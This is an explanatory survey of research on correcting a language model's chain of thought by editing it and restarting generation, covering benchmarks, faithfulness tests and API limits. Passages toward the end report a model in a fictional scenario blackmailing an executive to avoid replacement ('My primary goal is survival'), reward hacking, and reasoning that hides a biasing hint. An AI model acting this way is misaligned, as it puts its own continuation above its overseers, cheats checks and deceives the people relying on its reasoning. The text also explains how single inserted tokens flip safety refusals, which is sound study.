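A person can also describe a mistake and leave the rewriting to the model. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What if you said that differently?*, tested how well this works when the model sets out its reasoning in five different formats. They used 98 general reading questions from Quoref and 111 medical ones from PubMedQA. GPT-3.5 had got every question wrong in all five formats, so they were harder than average.

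Annotators read the reasoning and recorded the error's location and type, what was wrong, and how to fix it. The medical annotators worked in healthcare. GPT-3.5 then revised the reasoning and answered the question from the revised version, without seeing the passage again. In the table, "revised" is the percentage of cases in which the new reasoning incorporated the feedback, and "correct" is the percentage of new answers that were right.

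| Format of the reasoning | Quoref, revised | Quoref, correct | PubMedQA, revised | PubMedQA, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted sentences only | 50.0 | 29.7 | 71.0 | 15.0 |
| Quotes with an inference from each | 51.7 | 38.3 | 63.0 | 20.4 |
| Plan built from fixed operations | 57.9 | 38.6 | 55.8 | 8.7 |
| Subquestions and answers | 49.2 | 36.5 | 59.1 | 14.3 |
| Yes/no decision tree | 56.3 | 37.5 | 69.5 | 17.1 |

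On Quoref, the formats that spelled out the model's inferences did about equally well, and better than bare quotations. On PubMedQA, quotes with inferences did best and the rigid plan did worst. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that medical objections don't fit well into fixed operations. For example, one annotator pointed out that a study linking vitamin D to a joint disease had no control group. That comment is easy to add to free text, but there is no obvious place for it in a plan limited to operations such as "extract sentence" and "locate entity".

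Many revisions incorporated the feedback and still led to a wrong answer. With bare quotations on PubMedQA, 71% of the revisions did what the annotator asked but only 15% of the answers were right, so at least 56% of the revisions made the requested change without reaching the right answer. The feedback may have missed the real problem, or the model may have drawn the wrong conclusion from good reasoning, and the results don't show which. They also don't include a success rate for trying again without feedback, so the model might have reached some of the correct answers anyway.

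Annotators took six to eight minutes per piece of feedback. Cai and colleagues' editors needed only 45 seconds to change a step directly, but they were working on school maths problems, with no passage to read and no four-part form to fill in. Annotators found bare quotations the easiest format to comment on, though this format led to the fewest correct answers on Quoref. Chains that are easy to criticise may therefore not be easy to repair.

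### Decisions the editor has to make

An editor watching a model write can interrupt at the first apparent mistake or wait until the model finishes. Interrupting saves computation and leaves no later text built on the mistake to delete. But the editor has to read as fast as the model writes, and reasoning models often notice and retract their own mistakes. Hippo's users could pause the tree at any point, yet some said they would rather edit once it was complete, or even after reading the final response. When a chain follows a bad plan, though, an editor who waits has to read a lot of text that will need to be deleted.

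How much of the reasoning to replace depends on whether a fact or the plan is wrong. In the Hubble example, changing the date is enough. One Quoref question asks for the first name of a person whose son was a bachelor diplomat, and the model gave the son's name. Its facts were correct, but it was answering the wrong question, so the annotator told it to go on and find the parent.

*Vis-CoT* (2025), another editing interface, let users "graft" a corrected step onto the chain or cut away whole branches. They grafted steps mainly to fix arithmetic slips and misread conditions. When the reasoning relied on false facts or bad logic, they cut away branches and wrote new steps from their own knowledge.

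When a small change is enough, some evidence suggests leaving the rest of the chain as it is. Von Recum and colleagues had a language model reword chains that were correct so far, without changing their meaning, and the original model was less accurate when it continued from the reworded versions. The rewording had removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", which seem to help models catch their own errors. A human editor who cleans up a rambling chain might do the same damage, though the experiment didn't test human edits.

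The last decision is whether the edit may contain the answer. This is hard to avoid when the faulty step is the final one, as in the egg sum, where the corrected 26 is the answer. That is fine for a user who just wants the right number, but it is a problem for a researcher, because copying the answer from the edit doesn't show whether the model can reason from a correction.

Malaviya and colleagues told annotators not to reveal the answer and excluded feedback that did. In four of the five formats, the published Quoref percentages are consistent with only 57 to 64 of the 98 cases being counted. If all the missing cases were excluded for revealing the answer, more than a third of the feedback in those formats broke the instruction.

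## Restarting the model from the edited chain

After correcting a step, the editor has to get the model to continue from it. Suppose that in the egg example the model used the wrong 25 to calculate the week's takings, 7 × 25 = 175, and answered \$175. The editor then changes the 25 to 26. There are three common ways to restart the model, each of which gives it different text to work from.

| Method | What the model receives | What it writes |
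|---|---|---|
| Continuing | The question, then its own chain up to the corrected 2 × (16 − 3) = 26 | The next step, ideally 7 × 26 = 182 |
| Re-prompting | A new message containing the question and the edited chain | A new response from the beginning |
| Replying | The question, its first response, and a message such as "2 × 13 is 26, not 25" | A revised response |

### Continuing, re-prompting and replying

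Let $q$ be the question, $s_1, \ldots, s_{k-1}$ the steps before the error, and $\tilde{s}_k$ the corrected step. Continuing means sampling from

$$P_\theta(\text{continuation} \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_{k-1}, \tilde{s}_k).$$

The editor deletes everything after the corrected step and leaves the earlier steps unchanged. The model then generates only what follows the correction.

*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) describes annotators repeatedly editing a chain and restarting the model. An annotator reads the chain, finds the wrong step and adds a hint there, and the model resumes from the hint. If the new chain goes wrong somewhere else, the annotator adds another hint, and this continues until the chain is acceptable or the budget runs out. A hint in the annotator's own words will often be off-policy.

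Re-prompting puts the corrected step in the user's message instead of the model's own reasoning. The model then writes a new response, which may build on the supplied steps or work through them again. If it redid the egg sum instead of using the corrected line, it could repeat the mistake. Cai and colleagues restarted GPT-3 by re-prompting. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, with no separate turns for user and model, so re-prompting it was close to continuing.

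When a user replies with a correction, the mistake usually stays in the model's input, but some software removes the earlier reasoning between turns. One package for calling DeepSeek models normally leaves out previous reasoning when the user sends another message (pkg.go.dev, 2026). A user who objects to a line in the chain is then correcting text that is no longer in the model's input.

### Later steps that no longer fit

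If the editor leaves 7 × 25 = 175 in place, the model resumes after that line with only the answer left to write, and the nearest number to copy is 175. It might detect that the two lines disagree and recalculate, but it could also change the 26 back to 25. If the old answer is still there too, the model has nothing left to calculate.

Deleting everything after the edit avoids this problem, but it also deletes any later steps that were correct. The model has to write those again and may get them wrong.

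An experiment in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) removed only the failed attempts from a chain. A Claude model copied the first 20 words of each step and marked where each failed attempt began. A program then matched those quotations to the original text, allowing for small copying errors, to find the passage to remove. An editing tool could use the same technique to keep later steps that don't depend on the error, provided the model marked the boundaries correctly.

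### How Deep Interaction prepares the edited chain

Deep Interaction, the method Zhou and colleagues published in July 2026, restarts the model by re-prompting. The user edits the response as if revising a document, and software then processes the result in six steps:

1. *Difference tracking.* A standard algorithm for comparing two versions of a file finds what the user changed. It divides the chain into the text before the edit, the edit itself and the text after it.
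2. *Emphasis.* The software puts double asterisks around the edited text to draw the model's attention to it.
3. *Pruning.* In the text before the edit, it removes phrases that carry little information, such as "in this problem" or "to solve this".
4. *Removal.* It deletes the text after the edit, except for section headings, which may still give a useful outline.
5. *Masking.* It hides numbers outside the edited text, because familiar numbers may lead the model to reproduce its old answer. The original question still supplies the figures.
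6. *Re-prompting.* A second language model, the "CoT Reprompter", rewrites what remains as a short set of hints. The software adds these to the question and sends both to the original model in a new session.

In early trials, the model sometimes repeated its wrong ending because the edited input, even after the other processing, was still too similar to the original. The Reprompter is meant to fix this.

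Zhou and colleagues also offer mathematical arguments for their design, but these are weak. One proves that appending a model's own prefix to its input leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged. That is true of an unedited prefix, but it doesn't explain why a model would ignore an edit. Another, meant to justify pruning, derives two inequalities that contradict each other unless both sides are equal. The case for these steps therefore depends on the experiments.

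A physics problem from the paper shows how the processing affects a correction. Two connected objects weigh 10 N and 6 N, and the task is to find the tension in the string and the net force on the lighter object. The model assumed the objects were in balance, got two different tensions, and averaged them to 8 N. The editor wrote that the objects accelerate together, that the net force on the pair is 4 N, and that they share this force in proportion to their masses. The net force on the lighter object is therefore 4 × 6/16 = 1.5 N, and the tension is 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 N.

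The Reprompter kept the point about moving together but dropped both the 4 N and the rule for sharing it. It wrote instead that the net force "is the difference". According to the paper, the model still solved the problem on the first attempt, so the hint was good enough here, although the model never received the editor's actual correction.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 617 edited chains with their rewritten versions, and it judged that 87.2% preserved the user's correction. The model being corrected then got the targeted step right in 89.0% of those cases, compared with 69.6% of the 79 cases in which the rewriting had distorted the edit. Users of such a system would want to see the rewritten prompt before sending it.

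### How much editing gained over dialogue

The main test ran Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max on STEM20K, a set of 20,000 difficult maths, physics, chemistry and biology questions. The table gives the percentage of questions with fully correct reasoning and a correct answer after each round of correction. In expert mode, the editor could also do part of the calculation.

| Rounds of correction | Dialogue | Editing | Editing, expert mode |
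|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.15 | 54.15 | 54.15 |
| 1 | 65.18 | 74.89 | 82.36 |
| 2 | 72.93 | 79.27 | 86.45 |
| 3 | 78.72 | 81.52 | 89.55 |
| 4 | 80.35 | 86.69 | 92.41 |

The model initially failed 45.85% of the questions. One round of dialogue fixed about 24% of those failures, and one round of editing fixed about 45%. Across all questions, editing led by 9.7 percentage points after one round and 2.8 after three, though its lead grew again in the fourth. All the figures are somewhat generous because Zhou and colleagues ran each question twice and counted it as solved if either run succeeded.

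Smaller models benefited less from editing. On Gaokao-MM, a set of Chinese university entrance questions with images, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 41.8% after one round of editing and 40.6% after dialogue, a difference of 1.2 points. The difference was 2.5 points for the 32-billion-parameter version and 4.2 for the 72-billion one. A correction only helps if the model can do the remaining steps, and the smallest model often couldn't. Neither method worked well when a model had misread an image.

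Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the Reprompter, correction accuracy fell by 17.57%. Without the text processing (emphasis, pruning, removal and masking), it fell by 23.31%. Replacing the edit with three rounds of conversation history reduced it by only 10.89%, so the text processing seems to contribute more than the edit itself. The experiment removed all four kinds of processing together, so it can't show how much of the loss came from keeping outdated later steps.

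Editing used about 40% fewer tokens than dialogue on average, counting input and output. In the dialogue condition, the software sent the full history with every message, so token use rose with each round. A chat system that summarised earlier turns would narrow the difference.

Deep Interaction's lead over other forms of guided correction is much smaller. In a separate comparison, every method started at 81.6%. By the fifth round, Deep Interaction had reached 96.8%, and Interactive Reasoning, a step-by-step method that is presumably the approach behind the Hippo prototype, had reached 96.1%. Interactive Reasoning was ahead in the fourth round, 95.7% to 95.6%. With differences this small and no error bars, the results don't establish that either is better. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own work, reached only 90.6%, so having outside help mattered more than what form the help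 took.

These tests are also weak evidence about the long chains of reasoning models. The baseline models ran without a long-thinking mode, so the editors corrected ordinary step-by-step solutions. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with dialogue and other correction systems, but didn't report a test of continuing from the edited prefix alone. Continuing might work as well without the extra processing, or the model might repeat its old wrong ending.

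### Who made the corrections

A program called QAgent made most of the corrections in these experiments. Zhou and colleagues first tested 400 problems by hand, then built QAgent for the larger datasets. QAgent gives a second language model the first model's response and a reference solution. If the response is wrong, the second model writes feedback, and QAgent tries again until the answer is right or it reaches the round limit.

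An editor with the reference solution has a large advantage over a person who must work out what went wrong. In the published pseudocode, QAgent also adds written feedback to the question instead of changing a line of the chain. It is therefore unclear how closely the simulated edits resembled those a person would make in the interface.

To check the simulation, Zhou and colleagues took 200 of the hardest problems the model had failed and had students from highly ranked universities correct them too. This table gives the number solved by the end of each round:

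| Corrector | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAgent | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Students | 10 | 58 | 112 | 172 |

The students did somewhat better throughout, so QAgent's results on this sample did not overstate what people could achieve. But QAgent's totals rise by exactly 50 each time, which suggests that someone chose the problems according to the round in which QAgent solved them, though the paper doesn't explain the pattern. Similar totals also don't show that the students and QAgent solved the same problems or made similar corrections.

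The comparison doesn't show whether people do better by editing than by replying. The only direct evidence is a preliminary user study, in which the time per correction fell from 19.7 to 14.2 and satisfaction with the correction rose from 7.1 to 8.5. Zhou and colleagues don't give the unit of time or the number of participants.

### How one changed word redirects a chain

Continuing from an edited chain assumes that a small change in the prefix can redirect everything after it. Some of the clearest evidence for this comes from *REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a vector to steer a model towards refusing harmful requests. The researchers added the vector once, at the third token of the chain, to the model's hidden state (the list of numbers it computes internally for each token), then let the model write the rest normally. On an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from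 DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output), the share of harmful requests that led to both safe reasoning and a safe answer rose from 29% to 82%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how that one change affected the rest of the output. They compared four conditions, using 273 harmful requests and three random seeds:

| Condition | Change in safe outputs, percentage points |
|---|---|
| No change | 0 |
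| Hidden state edited | +50.67 |
| Only the next token replaced | +49.57 |
| Hidden state edited, next token kept as before | −0.24 |

Replacing the next token produced about 98% of the gain without any change to the hidden state. In a check of 272 cases, the edit changed that token 256 times, always from "I" to "the". Chains that would typically have begun "Okay, so I" began "Okay, so the" instead, and the model then refused far more often.

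Anyone who controls the prefix could have typed that word. Longer insertions also had large effects. Starting the chain with "First, let me think." raised the share of safe outputs from 28% to 78% before any hidden-state edit. An editor who rewrites an opening sentence for style could therefore change the output much more than intended.

The 98% figure applies to one position in one model. The same vector added 27 to 55 points when applied anywhere from the second to the sixth token, but only 8 to 12 points from the seventh to the ninth. On Qwen3-8B, which was already safe in about 80% of cases, the best gain in a small test was 5.86 points. A model's first few words may also determine whether it refuses or complies, but an opening phrase can't supply the particular number that the egg sum needs at a particular step.

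Editing a hidden state also gives less control over the next words than editing the text. In *VERS* (2026), software describes a hidden state in words, someone edits the description, and the software converts the change back into a vector. One edit, which told the model to continue, was applied just before paragraphs that the model had originally begun with "Wait". It reduced the share of paragraphs beginning with doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%, while a random vector of the same length reduced it to 94.1%. Someone editing the text can replace the "Wait" directly, although the model may still express the same doubt later.

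### Which models allow it

To continue from an edited chain, a user needs to see the full chain and send part of it back as the start of the model's output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls supplying this start "prefill". When a request ends with partial text in the model's role, a model that supports prefill continues directly from that text.

Users cannot restart current Claude models from an edited version of their reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic offered prefill only with extended thinking turned off. Thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that using prefill returns an error.

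Users can't see the full chain. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes responses that contain summaries of the reasoning. According to Anthropic, even the summary is optional for Claude Opus 5, and the API (the interface other programs use to call the model) rejects reasoning that a developer has edited, reordered or partly removed.

Newer restrictions also cover the text around the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API returns reasoning in encrypted form and checks that the earlier messages, tools and instructions haven't changed. The check applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. A developer who needs to change the earlier text can drop the reasoning and have the model respond without it. Anthropic introduced the check to make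 it harder for others to train models on Claude's reasoning without permission.

Claude users can still re-prompt or reply. They can ask Claude to show its steps in the visible answer, correct a line, and send the corrected version with the question in a new conversation. But the visible steps are separate from the hidden reasoning, so they may not include the one that caused the mistake.

DeepSeek is more open. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the API returns the chain of thought in its own field, next to the answer. Users can also supply a prefix, which the Go package's documentation describes as a separate beta feature. *Class DeepSeekAssistantMessage*, from the documentation for the programming tool Spring, describes a setting that marks a message's content as a prefix to complete. That content is separate from the reasoning field, so being able to start the answer doesn't guarantee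 that a user can restart the model from an edited chain.

Users can download open-weight models and run them themselves, which gives them control of the whole prefix. This let Zhang and colleagues force their model to begin with "First, let me think." For now, continuing from an edited chain is mainly practical with open-weight models.

Changing the reasoning while the model is still writing is harder to offer in a product. Zhou and colleagues considered having the model pause after each stage for confirmation, but decided that generating the whole response first was more practical. Their editing tool is on trial with invited users on SafeWork-R1, an online platform that offers several companies' models. Users can edit only the latest response, and the software locks that response's chain once they edit it or start a new round. Otherwise, someone could change an early step after later answers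 had relied on it.

The tool sends only the question and the edited chain, so the model loses the rest of the conversation. If the egg question had relied on a price from an earlier message, the user would have to add that price to the edited chain.

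## Checking that the model followed the correction

The final answer alone doesn't show whether an edit worked, because a restarted model can reach the right answer without using the correction, or use the correction and still get the answer wrong. In the egg example, the editor changed 25 to 26, so a week's takings should now be \$182. The edit can fail in three ways. The model may ignore the new number and write 7 × 25 = 175. It may reverse the correction, with a line such as "wait, that should be 25". Or its answer may not depend on the chain at all, so changing the number has no effect.

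### Anthropic's tests of 2023

Researchers began with the last of these failures, because they wanted to know whether a chain shows how a model really reached its answer. In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the chains of a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains averaged only four sentences. Three of the tests bear on editing:

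- *Truncation.* They cut the chain after each sentence and asked for the answer straight away.
- *Added mistakes.* A second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model wrote the rest of the chain from there.
- *Paraphrase.* They reworded the beginning of the chain and let the model continue.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The planted error changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

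The last two columns below show roughly how often changing the chain changed the answer, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), averaged over the possible positions of the change.

| Questions | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) | Effect of truncation | Effect of added mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
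| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On ARC Easy, the model gave nearly the same answers even when its chain of thought was changed, so correcting a sentence there would change very few answers. On LogiQA, writing a chain of thought barely improved accuracy, yet the model's answers depended on it more than they did in six of the other seven datasets. Edits may therefore matter even where reasoning barely improves accuracy.

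The scores for added mistakes are approximate. About a fifth of the added mistakes may not have been plausible, which would make the scores too low. But the model also wrote the rest of each chain by random sampling, so some answers would have changed even without a mistake, which would make the scores too high. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, and Lanham and colleagues concluded that the model was not relying on the exact wording.

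An editor can use this method by correcting 25 to 26, then restarting the model again with 27 in the same place. If the takings come out at \$189, the answer depends on that line. If they come out at \$182 both times, the model is getting its number from somewhere other than the corrected line.

### Which problems make the model rely on its chain

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a larger version of the mistake test on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took reasoning chains that had reached the right answer, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the corrupted step, openly correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table gives each model's ordinary accuracy and the percentage of continuations that followed the error.

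| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5, then 3.9 | 55.3, then 12.4 | 38.5, then 5.1 |
| MMLU | 74.8, then 22.3 | 40.8, then 62.8 | 52.4, then 2.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 57.9, then 40.9 | 40.1, then 65.5 | 20.2, then 16.8 |

Gemma and Llama followed the error more often on questions that were harder for them. The DeepSeek model, the only reasoning model of the three, rarely followed it.

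Comparing whole datasets is a little unfair because the school maths problems received different kinds of errors from the others. But the pattern also holds within MMLU, where Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. It holds for changed numbers too, with Gemma following 3.9% of them on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. Adding one to a number had about as much effect as more than doubling it. Errors planted early in the chain were followed more often (33.5%) than late ones (22.5%), partly because more steps remained to build on them.

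Measuring whether a model ignored an error or corrected it was very hard. A language model sorted the continuations that hadn't followed the error, and the share it labelled "ignored" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of its instructions. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed completely on which ones had followed the error. In a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, they counted 24% as following it, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The order of the three datasets stayed the same, but the table probably exaggerates the differences between them.

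This is mildly encouraging for someone correcting chains, because the chains that need correcting come disproportionately from questions near the limit of a model's ability, where ordinary models rely most on what is already written. However, Jia and Mu planted wrong steps in right chains and did not test the reverse. Benefiting from a right step is harder than following a wrong one, because the model has to get everything after it right as well, rather than just copy it forward.

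### Disturbing the chains of reasoning models

The low figures for the DeepSeek model agree with the much larger experiment by von Recum and colleagues, published in February 2026. They disturbed the chains of nine reasoning models in seven ways:

| Kind | What went into the chain |
|---|---|
| Harmless | A correct next step written by another model; a rewording of the whole chain so far |
| Noise | Random characters; a paragraph from Wikipedia |
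| Misleading | A wrong step; an invented mathematical fact; the opening of a chain about another topic |

Each change came at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the reasoning, and the model then continued from there eight times. The questions were 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had already solved. A model passed if at least five of its eight continuations were right.

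The models nearly always passed. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Early changes did more damage than late ones, and rewording, which removes expressions of doubt, reduced accuracy most consistently.

In an unaltered chain of reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. After most of the changes, that share jumped, then returned to normal within about five sentences. After paraphrasing, the share dropped below 8%, and seven of nine models wrote shorter chains. Paraphrasing may have done no harm in 2023 because a four-sentence chain from an ordinary model contained little self-checking to remove.

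Every chain in the experiment was on course for the right answer, so a model that went back to its earlier reasoning counted as a success. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that reasoning models resist correction, though the same tendency would lead a model back to its error if the chain were wrong.

There are hints, though, that the models were judging the inserted text rather than just rejecting whatever looked foreign. In one example, the researchers inserted a correct step that wrote a three-digit number as 500 + 10a + b. The model responded "Wait, actually, that's correct", tried it on the number 23, and carried on. Eight of the nine models lengthened their chains by 9% to 32% after a wrong step, compared with roughly 0% to 14% after another model's correct step. This is consistent with the models usually noticing the difference, but they could already solve these problems.

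### Correct steps on problems the model fails

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested a situation closer to an editor's. They chose problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts, began its reasoning with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's correct reasoning, and let the weaker model finish.

Guidance helped very little in maths. With it, no model solved more than 9.2% of the problems that all ten tested models had found too hard. When each model was tested on its own set of failed problems, which were easier on average, the models solved 20% to 35%. Even these figures are inflated, because about 19% of the guiding passages already contained the correct answer. Sometimes the models rejected that answer and followed a wrong approach. They did better in programming, solving 21% to 47% of the shared problems.

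Someone editing a model's reasoning could reasonably expect better results than these. Li and Goyal left out the weaker model's own reasoning because errors in it might have kept the model on a wrong approach. The model therefore had to continue a partial solution it hadn't written, to a problem beyond its ability. Correcting one error in otherwise sound reasoning gives the model a much easier task. In the Deep Interaction experiments, where a program made most of the corrections, models usually got the corrected step right.

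The same researchers also tested whether models could recover from a distraction, in this case part of a reasoning chain for a different question. Across 15 models, the average recovery rate was 74.9% on maths problems that all of them could solve. Skill at maths did not predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the best maths scores but recovered 33.4% of the time, while the far weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time.

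Distractions at the very start were the most harmful. Keeping the first paragraph of the original chain, where models tend to restate the question, raised recovery above 83.5% for all but two models. An editor should probably keep that paragraph even if it looks like padding.

Mistakes that models make unaided also seem to do more harm when they come early. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a reasoning model's first step pointed to a wrong answer, its final answer was usually wrong too, and calls these models' ability to correct themselves overstated. This is a correlation, and hard questions would produce both errors. Still, it is a reason for caution about the near-perfect recoveries, which were on problems the models had already solved.

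*InT* (2026) describes instructions for a model that repairs faulty solutions. The model can insert a corrective step either before the error, to steer around it, or after it. A step inserted after the error leaves the mistake in the prefix, so it has to identify the mistake explicitly, reject it and then continue correctly. The instructions also tell the model to skip any error that the chain later retracts.

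### Do handwritten sentences work?

A person's sentence is usually off-policy, and two experiments disagree about whether off-policy text can change what a model decides.

Macar and colleagues used a fictional scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to expose him. To try to deter it, the researchers inserted a sentence into its chain of thought, such as one expressing doubt or an ethical concern. Some of these sentences were handwritten, and others came from a different model or another run of the same model. For comparison, the researchers also resampled from the same point and selected sentences the model itself generated there that had the desired meaning.

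The handwritten and borrowed sentences barely changed how often the model used blackmail. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated it.

A 2026 experiment, published as a blog post, got the opposite result. It included a blackmail scenario with DeepSeek R1 and a test of reward hacking, which means cheating to pass a task's checks. In both, inserting prewritten text into the chain of thought reduced the bad behaviour, and resampling did not.

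The two experiments used the word "resampling" for different procedures:

| | Macar and colleagues | Blog experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What resampling did | Selected sentences that expressed a wanted idea, such as doubt | Regenerated text until certain keywords were gone, in up to ten attempts |
| What insertion did | Added a short, general sentence at a chosen point | Added prewritten steering text, often several times in one chain |
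| Where insertions went | Mainly the five positions with most influence on the outcome | Random positions, or wherever a keyword appeared |

In the blog experiment's blackmail test, the keywords included "leverage" and "pressure". A model can plan blackmail without either word, and the researchers observed that resampling tended to produce the same behaviour in different phrasing. Their procedure removed words without introducing a new idea, whereas Macar and colleagues introduced one and kept only the samples that contained it.

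The insertions weren't comparable either, because one general remark such as "But is that ethical?" is easier to ignore than a reminder repeated every tenth of the chain. Random placement did best in most of the blog experiment's settings, but replacing text at the keywords worked better in the reward-hacking test, perhaps because words such as "cheat" more reliably signaled what was coming.

The results are compatible. A single generic sentence has little effect, repeated text can have a large effect, and a sentence the model could have written itself works well if it expresses the right idea. This is an interpretation, because neither experiment tested all three on the same model and scenario.

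Macar and colleagues also compared the text just before and just after each insertion. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan 64.7% of the time, almost as often as resampled ones did (67.4%), but hardly changed its final decisions. In one case, they inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" and the model switched from thinking about a passcode to thinking about the executive's affair. An editor who reads only the next few lines could easily mistake such a change for a successful correction.

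Neither experiment replaced a wrong fact with a right one, as an editor of the egg sum does. When Macar and colleagues repeated their test on maths problems, the model ignored only 9.2% of handwritten sentences, compared with 24.5% in the blackmail scenario. It ignored 32.3% of the resampled ones. The researchers suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context. A specific correction such as 2 × 13 = 26 may well work better than a vague expression of doubt, but the sentences they inserted into the maths problems were also general.

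### Resilience

When an editor deletes a step, the model may write it again. In the earlier example about oranges, an editor removed a line that subtracted sweets, but the model could still subtract them two lines later.

Macar and colleagues call the persistence of an idea its *resilience*. To measure it, they delete the sentence that expresses the idea, resample from that point, and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If the match is close enough, they delete that sentence too and resample from there. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives.

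This also lets them measure what a sentence does to the outcome when the idea is really gone. Let $A$ be the model's final decision with the sentence $S_i$ in place, and $A'$ its decision in runs where nothing similar to $S_i$ appears at any later position $j$. The effect is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big],$$

where $T_j$ is the new sentence at position $j$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, with 0 meaning identical.

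In the blackmail scenario, statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had the lowest resilience, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Removing them had almost no effect (0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that laid out a plan were harder to remove and had larger effects. The most alarming line in a chain may therefore not be the best one to edit. An editor who deletes a step should search the rest of the new chain for the same idea before concluding that the deletion had no effect.

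### Errors that are not in any one step

Sometimes the reasoning has no faulty step to find. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model exam questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They picked 40 questions on which the hint noticeably raised the share of wrong answers, and for each question they picked a chain of thought that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question and had the model continue from the first sentence of the chain, then from the first two, and so on, 100 times from each point.

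The more of the chain they supplied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, even though the hint was gone. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had biased many small choices, including how often the model stopped to reconsider. Across all the chains, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

When a hint in the question has biased a model's reasoning, someone reading it for the first error might find nothing plainly wrong. Changing one sentence would leave the rest of the reasoning biased, and the hint would still influence everything the model wrote next. It is better to remove the hint and start again.

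### When the correction is wrong

A model that readily follows corrections will also follow bad ones, as Deep Interaction's developers warn. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared correcting a model with misleading it in a related situation. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, then saw answers from six simulated colleagues and answered again. Sometimes all six colleagues gave the right answer, and sometimes they all gave the same wrong one. In a mixed condition, three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

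When some of the six colleagues were right and others were wrong, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers and fixed 32.7% of their wrong ones. When all six were wrong, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, an increase of 47 points. When all six were right, the models fixed 51.5% of their wrong answers, an increase of only 19 points.

Part of that gap comes from the design. The right answer already had the most support in the mixed condition, so models that started out wrong were getting help before the comparison began. Qu et al. point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that the colleagues in the experiment gave no reasons. The raw rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer than the gains.

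The models also varied widely around these averages. Qwen2.5-7B accepted the unanimous answer almost every time, whether it was wrong (95.5%) or right (98.2%). Gemma-2-9B gave up only 18.4% of its right answers and fixed only 5.0% of its wrong ones. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help them separate good advice from bad, and asking them to reflect made them less likely to change their answers, whether the advice was good or bad.

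None of this involved an edited chain. An editor's wrong step might be more persuasive than a bare answer, because it comes with reasoning and appears in the model's own text. It might also be easier to catch, since the model can check a calculation, unlike an opinion. The reasoning models in von Recum and colleagues' experiment usually caught planted errors on problems they could already solve. On harder problems, a model may not notice a bad correction.

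### Measuring what the edit added

A researcher can measure how much an edit added by comparing it with plain resampling. Suppose 400 wrong answers are divided at random into two groups of 200. In one group, the model restarts from just before the first error with no edit, and 60 answers (30%) come out right. In the other, a person corrects the erroneous step, the model continues from there, and 120 (60%) come out right.

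The edit has not fixed 60% of the errors in any useful sense, because about half of those would have been fixed anyway. The gain is 30 percentage points. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.047,$$

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 9 points. The true gain is plausibly anywhere from 21 to 39 points. With 20 answers in each group instead of 200, the margin would be about 29 points, and the same result would be barely distinguishable from no gain.

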